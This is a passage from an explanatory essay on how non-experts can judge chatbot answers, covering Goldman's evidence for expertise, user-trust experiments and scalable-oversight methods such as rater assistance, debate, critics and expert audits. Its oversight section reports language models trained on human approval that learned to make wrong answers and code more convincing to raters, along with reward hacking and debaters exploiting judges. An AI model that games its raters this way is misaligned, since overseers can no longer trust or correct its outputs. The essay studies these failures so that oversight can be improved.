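A lay user who can't tell whether a study supports halving the linezolid dose can still consider whether the chatbot is usually right about such things. Similarly, people who can't check a doctor's or mechanic's advice often look for reasons to trust the person giving it.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that they trust enough to settle the matter. He compares the novice to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for similar checks on experts and listed five kinds of evidence. The chatbot column below is adapted from his list.

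| Evidence | For human experts | For chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert rebuts the other's points and gets no good reply | One chatbot defends its answer better than another |
| Agreement | Most other experts take the same side | Other chatbots, or the same one asked again, give the same answer |
| Credentials | Degrees, licences, ratings by other experts | Test scores and rankings |
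| Interests and biases | Payment from a drug company | The developer's commercial interests, habits that training rewards |
| Track record | Past predictions or repairs that worked | Past answers that turned out to be right |

A user is in the novice's position after asking two chatbots about linezolid and getting "halve the dose" from one and "leave it unchanged" from the other. A user who asks only one chatbot can look for the same evidence but has no conflicting answer to prompt the search.

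### Applying the list to a chatbot

Arguments are the weakest evidence. Most of what an expert says to support a view is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't judge whether it is true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other can't, which is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs, since a well-coached witness has both. A chatbot has both too, and can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

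In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had language models argue for right and wrong answers to reasoning questions. People who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one. Among those who were 90% confident, right answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Novices are rarely that confident, so argument helps them least. Argument can also do harm. On questions where the model's answer was always wrong, a conversation with it changed 42% of people's minds, compared with 17% for a one-line statement of the same answer.

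Agreement is worth more, but only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two sources each asserting it. Then

odds after hearing both = odds before × P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H).

If Y repeats whatever X asserts, as a guru's follower would, the last fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

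Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of yes-or-no questions about drugs right, and a user with no prior opinion asks it one. The user should be 80% sure of its answer. If a second chatbot has the same accuracy and makes independent mistakes, its agreement raises this to 94%. If it instead agrees with 90% of the first's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its agreement raises this to only 86%. Chatbots learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many mistakes, and a lay user cannot know how many.

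Asking several chatbots the same question, or one chatbot several times, can help a user catch a bluff, because disagreement between the answers is informative even if agreement is not. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which was a clear warning that took no expertise to notice. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus concludes that asking repeatedly is little better than asking once, which is too pessimistic.

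As for credentials, Magnus doubts that a chatbot could be an authority, since it has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world. Magnus acknowledges an experiment in which a model trained only on records of Othello games formed an internal representation of the board, but replies that a chatbot would mix any such representation with everything else written about Othello. This argument is about how a chatbot works, while a user mainly needs to know how often it is right. Goldman defines expertise by results, so an expert is someone with many true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. Leading models now outscore specialists on GPQA's science questions, and anyone who argues that these models can't be reliable sources has to explain that success.

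Magnus's better point about reliability scores is that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. A pharmacy degree is evidence that someone knows about linezolid, because people who have learned the rest of pharmacy have usually learned that too. A model's average score is weaker evidence that it knows about any one drug. The most useful credential would be a score for the version in use, on similar questions, that also counts how often the model guesses.

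Evidence of interests is useful for judging human experts. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with funding from drug companies. But such evidence doesn't help users catch a model's error like a halved linezolid dose, because no developer profits from it. Interests matter more when a company uses a chatbot to sell something, and even then users may misread the signs. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers told an assistant to mislead participants. Participants who knew it had been wrong four times in a row still thought honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

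Goldman also worries about biases that a whole profession shares, because they make agreement among its members misleading. Models share such a bias if their developers all tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Several models may then give a confident answer when the right response is "I don't know".

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must have knowledge that the rest of us lack, and we can recognise this without acquiring that knowledge ourselves. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one drug out of thousands and the patient recovers. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose instructions repeatedly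 get a broken air conditioner working, if the user can see the result.

### Does it take an expert to judge an expert?

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people use evidence of this kind but denies that novices can use it to decide whom to trust, because using it well takes the expertise they lack. Climate sceptics, for example, dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. To rule that out, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists rely on one another's work and how much reliance is healthy, which differs from field to field. Track records can be just as hard to interpret. A driver whose new brake pads work well can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but may not know whether the car needed them.

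Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts judge questions outside their own field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between experts does much the same with even less knowledge. On his account, people use credentials and similar cues to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to someone with its degree, so the result is only as reliable as their initial trust.

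This describes chatbot users fairly well. Someone who trusts a model because of its low hallucination rate is trusting the firm that measured the rate. The brake-pad problem also arises with linezolid, because a patient who recovers on half the usual dose might have recovered on the full dose too. The recovery doesn't show that the chatbot was right to recommend halving it.

But Levy is mainly concerned with disputes that persist, often because somebody works to keep them going. He concedes that some track records are easy to judge, but replies that disputes where this is so tend not to last. Many of the questions people ask chatbots have settled answers, and nobody is campaigning to confuse the public about linezolid. The user only needs to check whether the chatbot's answer matches the prescribing information. Trust in that document is well placed even if the user couldn't defend it to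 a sceptic, so the user can also trust an answer that matches it. Levy's argument is much harder to answer where specialists disagree, as they do about adjusting linezolid doses to drug levels in the blood.

Bluffs may be even harder to catch in what Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls cognitive islands, which are fields where only experts can recognise other experts. A field is an island if non-experts have no test of expertise in it and it has no link to another field with such a test. Ethics and art are plausible examples. No later event will expose a chatbot's empty interpretation of a poem the way a wrong eclipse prediction exposes a bad astronomer. Novices also risk a vicious circle, in which they choose a bad expert and learn bad judgement from them. A reader who learned about poetry from a chatbot and then used those lessons to judge the chatbot could get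 caught in one.

Medicine, law and engineering aren't islands, since anyone can see that a patient has died or a bridge has collapsed. Even on an island, answers usually include some claims that outsiders can check. Someone who can't assess an interpretation of a poem can still check whether the quoted lines are in it, and an invented quotation is a good reason to doubt the rest. Nguyen also rejects the extreme view that novices can make no use of expert testimony on an island. For most chatbot users, the more likely problem is that a test exists but they learn the result only after they have acted, or never learn it.

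### Track records with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues measured how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time for some participants and the wrong answer every time for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

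The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Participant confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

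People trusted the better assistant more when they got feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably lower their trust (the gap between 38% and 48% is within what chance would produce). Trust seems to start high and fall if people learn of mistakes. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation.

The third experiment also shows that a good track record can mislead users. The assistant's last answer was always wrong, and participants had been 95% confident in the right one on average. Yet 67% gave up their correct answer because the assistant had just been right four times, which was a good reason to trust it.

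Participants without feedback had unusually little to go on. Of the first four questions, each participant had got two confidently right and two confidently wrong. An assistant that was always right therefore disagreed with them twice, and so did one that was always wrong. More generally, suppose that a user is right with probability m and a model with probability r, and that their mistakes are independent. On a question with two possible answers, they agree with probability

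a = m·r + (1 − m)(1 − r).

If m, the user's chance of being right, is 0.5, the user and the model agree half the time however accurate the model is. If m is 0.9, the user agrees with a perfect model 90% of the time and with a model that is always wrong 10% of the time. Experts can therefore use their own knowledge as feedback on the model, but people who know nothing about the subject can't. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have blocked this kind of learning. Their result without feedback is best read as a finding about users whose own opinions don't help them check the model, which is roughly the position novices are in.

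The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, averaging about 21 years old. The fourth used adults recruited online but always gave feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from students. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and none of the questions required specialist training. The assistant was also instructed to persuade and allowed to make things up. A model that bluffs because it lacks a fact may argue less forcefully, or give up sooner when the user objects.

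### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Users who can judge neither the claim nor the model can still decline to form an opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with access to a chatbot almost stopped doing so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers picked details that Step 3.5 Flash, the model some participants could consult, almost always got wrong.

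When no money was at stake, participants without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with AI declined 1% to 6%. It made no difference whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. In the three experiments that scored answers for correctness, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised the average from 30 to 76 out of 100.

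Most of the damage came from wrong answers that people would not have given without AI. In the fourth experiment, participants without AI got 28% of the questions right, declined to answer 32%, and got 40% wrong. Participants with AI got 87% wrong.

Other participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They could therefore expect to gain from answering only when they were more than 50% likely to be right, as under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed for models with t set at 0.5. When the researchers repeated the rule before every question, participants asked the AI for help less often, and those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. Those without AI declined 41%. Judging by the average results, access to AI increased the expected loss from about half a cent to 6 cents per question.

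Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot has generally been right about films has a reason to accept its answer about a football shirt. Newer models often got these questions right, though GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest one. The researchers say they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually correct. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, since it means some people dropped an answer they would have got right.

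The result is still bad for novices, because they ought to suspend judgement when they find no good evidence about a model, and just seeing an answer makes them much less likely to do so. A model that wrote "I don't know" might make it easier for its users to say the same, but these experiments didn't test one.

### Thinking hard and admitting ignorance

Some people resist bad advice better than others without knowing more about the subject. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who scored higher on "need for cognition", the tendency to engage in demanding thought, were harder to persuade. The assistant's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for participants who scored one standard deviation higher. This effect was small compared with that of feedback, and its statistical significance was borderline after correction for testing ten traits.

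Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't protect participants, although those who rated themselves higher answered slightly more questions correctly. Jones and colleagues suggest a willingness to think carefully may be more useful than expertise. Their data can't establish that, because only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", and nobody tested whether those were accurate.

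Intellectual humility, or awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, might also help. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, asked 99 Polish university students how fallible they thought their views on health were. Each student then read one of three dialogues GPT-4 had written about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, another included claims such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the third described muscles generating electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

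Humbler students found the pseudoscience less credible. The correlation between humility and credibility was −0.39 for the milder version and −0.46 for the stronger one, compared with −0.04 for the accurate dialogue. If this is right, humility helps students catch pseudoscience without making them more likely to doubt accurate text. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that epistemic vigilance still works on AI text because it responds to content. Students found the dialogue just as credible whether or not they thought an AI had written it.

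There were only 33 students and one dialogue in each group, and the difference between the correlations for the accurate and strongest versions could be due to chance (p = 0.074). An analysis that combined the two pseudoscientific groups found a significant difference, which Rządeczka and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive. They didn't measure how much the students knew about health, so the humbler ones may simply have been better informed.

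The content was also strange enough for the students to notice. The claim that muscles rewire the brain with electromagnetic fields is far-fetched, like the neon green Sun in the earlier experiment on fabrications of different sizes. Most specialist bluffs are less extravagant. A humble lay user has no more reason than an arrogant one to think that the kidneys don't clear most of a linezolid dose. Humility is more likely to help by prompting the user to look it up.

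### Carrying a verdict from one field to another

A pharmacist who wants tax advice from a chatbot might first test it on pharmacy. Magnus calls this calibration, which means checking a source on what you already know and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This works with people because it would be a strange coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours does. Magnus argues that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is weak evidence of its reliability on another, even a closely related one.

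The example in *On trusting chatbots* is the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers use. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about it without any preamble, the model replied that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a related and widely discussed topic, the model could give a pretty good answer and then go on to write several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. A philosopher who had tested it on inductive risk would have trusted it just where it began to bluff. (In one exchange it named the thesis after James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, an error that anyone could catch from the name alone.)

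That was the version of ChatGPT available in 2023, and current models are far better. But the example fits the earlier explanation of why models guess. Inductive risk appears often in print and the thesis hardly ever does, so the question about the thesis was much harder for the model, even though both questions came from the same field. A pharmacist who tests a chatbot on penicillin will learn little about how it handles an obscure tax ruling. Questions about rarely used drugs would be a better test, because their answers, like the tax ruling, seldom appear in print.

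Even a well-designed test has to be long. A model that bluffed on 14% of such questions would still answer 20 of them without bluffing about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 3% with the same confidence, the pharmacist would need about 100 answers without a bluff. Even then, the test would cover only pharmacy. Tax law may have less public text, change more often or vary more between countries. The pharmacist cannot judge how much that matters, so using the result to judge the model's tax answers would be a form of epistemic trespassing.

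Distrust probably carries over from one subject to another better than trust does. If a chatbot invents a clinical trial, the pharmacist has learned that it will make up a source when it lacks one, and there is no obvious reason it would do this only in pharmacy. Finding no invented sources is weaker evidence, since the model may have known the answers. A pharmacist who catches an invention should look up the chatbot's tax references too, but need not reject its tax advice, which could still be right most of the time.

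People may resist a model's false claims without concluding that the model is unreliable. In the experiments without feedback, participants resisted the assistant's false claims more than its true ones during the first four conversations. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 48% of those it disagreed with when its answer was false and 81% when it was true. Yet participants who had heard only false claims were just as ready to follow it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An expert who catches a bluff in their own field has better reason to conclude this, but the experiments don't show whether experts would still distrust the model when they next ask about something else.

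A user's judgment of a model also stops being reliable when the developer changes the model. Goldman reasons that if we have verified some experts, we can expect the people they train to be competent too. Users have less reason to extend their trust or distrust of a chatbot to its successor. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell so sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that even careful testing of the older model would have led a user to greatly overestimate how often the newer one guessed.

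## Oversight of models by people who are not experts

A user who accepts a bluff about linezolid makes a single mistake, but a rater who accepts it also influences the next version's answers if the developer trains the model on those ratings. Developers and organisations also ask people to review the work of released models, and those people often know less about the subject than the task requires. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise models on tasks they couldn't judge unaided.

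### How approval can reward bluffing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. Whether an answer is true therefore affects training only if it affects people's ratings.

Suppose that a model answers a share a of questions correctly, and that its raters have a hit rate of h and a false alarm rate of f. The share of answers they approve is

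approval = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h) = (1 − h) + a(h − f).

Greater accuracy raises approval only in proportion to h − f, the rate at which raters reject bad answers minus the rate at which they reject good ones. If the two rates are equal, greater accuracy does not raise approval. In the MedHalu study, h − f for answers to medication questions was 0.46 among people with health degrees and 0.22 among lay people. Training on the lay people's verdicts would therefore have rewarded accuracy about half as much as training on the verdicts of those with health degrees.

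Approval also rises when raters find false answers harder to reject. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly (a = 0.5), and raters reject 60% of its false answers (h = 0.6) and 20% of its correct ones (f = 0.2). Raters then approve 60% of its answers. If its false answers become more convincing and h falls to 0.35, approval rises to 72.5%. To gain as much from accuracy alone, the model would have to answer 81% of questions correctly. The fall in h also shrinks h − f from 0.4 to 0.15, so further training on the same raters' approval rewards accuracy even less.

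*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, and the other wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests.

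| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, which measure overreliance in the terms used here. The increases were 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's abstract gives them as percentages. In relative terms, approval of wrong outputs rose by about 60% on both tasks. The models' correctness barely changed. On the first version of the reading task, the share of raters' verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

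Training made the models' errors harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with fewer of the contradictions that a reader can catch without knowing the subject. Its invented evidence also fitted the answer better. Wrong programs written after training were harder to read, and often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote.

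When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The raters weren't novices, and those on the reading task had the source in front of them, so they probably lacked time more than knowledge. In the programming task, the reward came from simple automated tests chosen to resemble the raters' own checks. Presumably, any weak check, human or automatic, could train a model to pass it without doing the task.

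Later work is consistent with this result. In the 2025 shopping scenarios described earlier, training on human feedback quadrupled how often a small Llama model claimed product features it had no information about. Neither experiment measured how strong the effect is in current commercial models, which are much larger and learn from a wider mix of rewards.

### What happens when raters get an AI assistant

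An obvious response is to give the raters help from an AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting lies in a model's conversations and deciding whether a robot's plan was dangerous. The study combined three raters' answers into a committee verdict and compared it with a model's own answer.

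Their two main measures are

opportunity = P(people right, model wrong)
risk = P(people wrong, model right).

Unassisted committees answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk). An overseer who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. One who always overruled the model would gain 12.7 points but lose 15.5, and so score lower than one who accepted every answer. Being able to overrule a model therefore helps only overseers who can tell these two cases apart.

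Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

| Help for the raters | Compared with | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
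|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but committees with candidate answers were right much less often on the questions where the model needed correcting. The opportunity for correction fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not see that its reviewers now corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

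The researchers had tried to discourage deference by shuffling the candidates and leaving out the model's confidence. But on questions about deception where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On dangerous robot plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This seems to be at least partly because raters became more inclined to accept any plan, safe or dangerous.

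These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned. The assisted raters may therefore have differed from the others. The assistants also had no web search, while the models used for comparison had it on two of the eight question sets. This could help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. But both kinds of assistance produced the same pattern, which matches the results of the randomized experiments on explanations, so deference is a likely cause, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

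Using software to choose between the person's answer and the model's captured little of the possible gain in accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best decision rule for each combination, chosen after the fact, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Replacing the people with another model looks no better, since the two models' errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than with human errors (0.41). Showing people the evidence without the model's verdict may be more promising. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 fact-checking study by Jain and others in which this helped raters rely on the model more appropriately.

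In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the original gain could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That policy helps only when people know things the model doesn't, so it doesn't help on subjects where the overseer is a novice.

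### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend when the opponent knows as much as the speaker. The judge doesn't need to know the subject but has to recognise when an objection succeeds, as Goldman's novice does when listening to two experts. If one model claims that the kidneys clear most of a linezolid dose, the other can rebut it by quoting the prescribing information, which a lay judge can look up. When the argument depends on two technical claims that the judge can't check, debate offers much less.

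*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results for debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. In 2023, debate beat advice from a single expert when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage and used AI judges, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

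Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 of up to 100 words per turn, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When participants instead questioned a single model that might be defending either statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

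This is good evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to the truth. Judges chose between two statements, so a debate that left them all undecided would have raised their score from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates, and with so few, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The difference between the final scores for debate (57.6%) and the single adviser (48.8%) could also be due to chance.

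Pooling the independent verdicts of small groups, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, more convincingly above chance. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges in the debate and discussion groups were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Acting only on those confident verdicts would leave nearly three quarters of the cases undecided.

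A simpler version of the idea is to show people one argument for each answer, without rebuttals. Recchia and colleagues tested it on 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An OpenAI model from 2023 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers.

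People who read both arguments first scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. They did better when the model was wrong, but they also moved less towards its answers in general, with no significant evidence that they had become more selective. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate. The arguments, like a warning, may mostly have made people less willing to accept the model's answers.

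Some participants used skill to catch the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

Debate could also replace ordinary ratings during training, which would directly address the feedback loop. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others in which training on debates reduced reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task, compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. AI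 judges are not a reliable substitute for people here. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Models as critics

A critic is a model that lists the faults in another model's answer. The non-expert then has to decide whether each criticism is right, which can take as much knowledge as judging the answer. If the critic writes "I can find no record of this trial", anyone can search for the trial. But a lay user who reads "this dose ignores non-renal clearance" has to judge both the original dose and the technical objection to it.

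Critics also raise false alarms, and as with the expert in the earlier example, these matter most when the model rarely bluffs. If 2% of answers are bluffs and a critic flags 80% of the bluffs and 10% of the sound answers, only 14% of the flagged answers will be bluffs. A pharmacist could tell which ones they are, but a lay reviewer would have to either trust the critic and throw out many good answers, or ignore it and miss the bluffs it caught. If the critic was trained on the same text as the model, it may also miss the same errors.

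In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved the performance of individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. There is thus no sign that the people contributed anything the critic lacked. Wen and colleagues noted the same year that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

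A model can also advise people on how to check its answer. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants research GPT-4's long answers online, and gave half of them guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This result is less encouraging than that of the earlier experiment in which searching lowered people's belief in fabrications. It suggests that people sometimes search for support instead of errors.

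### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A lay reviewer can't judge the advice "leave the linezolid dose unchanged", but could check some narrower points in the prescribing information, such as whether the kidneys clear most of the drug and whether the manufacturer recommends a lower dose in kidney failure. When a task is split this way, the non-expert only has to answer each small question and follow the sources. In the earlier study of clinical notes, AI judges caught far more omissions when they checked fact by fact.

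Some tasks can't be usefully split into smaller questions. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yuzheng Xu and others in which splitting helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Splitting doesn't expose paltering either, because every statement in such an answer can be true.

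Small mistakes also add up. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts and an answer has ten parts, the chance of rejecting a completely sound answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The reviewer could look again at each rejected part, but that takes time. It also usually requires a domain expert, or a model that the reviewer is supposed to be checking, to decide which parts matter and whether the list is complete.

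In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, Gemini divided the task into parts and did most of the work. On one set of cultural knowledge questions, it answered 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it answered all of them. The raters were mostly approving the model's work in smaller pieces. However, on questions about when law or medicine justifies treating groups of people differently, splitting the questions and showing candidate answers each raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Splitting may work best when people answer the parts themselves, at least before they see the model's answers.

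### How many answers an expert has to audit

Domain experts are too few and too expensive to check every answer, but they can audit a sample. The non-expert then only has to choose the sample fairly and find the right expert, such as a pharmacist for a question about the antibiotic linezolid, and doesn't have to judge any answers.

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are bluffs and that the expert catches each bluff with probability h. In a random sample of n answers, the probability of catching at least one is

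1 − (1 − p·h)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, the sample has to satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·h).

If the bluff rate is 2% and the expert never misses a bluff, n is 149. The approximation 3/(p·h) gives 150. The table shows what happens when the expert misses some bluffs, assuming that each answer takes ten minutes to check.

| Expert's hit rate | Answers to audit | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 25 |
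| 80% | 186 | 31 |
| 50% | 299 | 50 |
| 30% | 498 | 83 |

A hit rate of 30% is plausible, since physicians in a study mentioned earlier caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in medical text. At this rate, developers who spot-check 20 answers have at most a one-in-three chance of finding a bluff. Wen and colleagues add that training on approval could fool the developers as well as the raters, which would lower h and make a short spot check even less informative.

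Answers that the expert flags also need a second check, preferably against a source. An expert with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would, on average, flag about three bluffs and 18 sound answers in a sample of 186. Without the second check, the audit would appear to find bluffs even in a model that had none.

The organisation running the audit also has to know h. It could plant known bluffs among the answers and count how many the expert finds, but planted errors can differ from natural ones, as the programming study with deliberate bugs suggested. Experts may also catch a smaller share of bluffs as bluffs become rarer. If the expert never recognises one kind of bluff, the organisation cannot tell from a clean audit how common that kind is.

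Knowing where a model is weak can greatly reduce the number of answers an overseer has to check. Suppose that 5% of questions are about rarely used drugs, and that the model bluffs on 40% of those and never on the rest. It still bluffs on 2% of questions overall. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bluff, an expert who never misses one would need to check 149 answers drawn at random from the whole pool, but only six about rarely used drugs, because the chance that none of the six is a bluff is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. An expert who knows which drugs seldom appear in print can choose that sample better than a lay overseer can.

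A model that bluffs in 2% of a million answers produces 20,000 bluffs, and even a perfect audit finds only the ones in its sample. The audit can give a hospital reason not to use the model for rare drugs, or give a developer better ratings to train on, but it doesn't help a lay user tell whether an unaudited answer is a bluff.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and education, and AI used as a safety component of regulated products. Dosing software sold as a medical device might count as high-risk, but a general chatbot answering a patient's question about linezolid probably would not.

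Article 14 is mainly a rule about design, though people often cite it as the rule on overseers' competence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The article mentions competence only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

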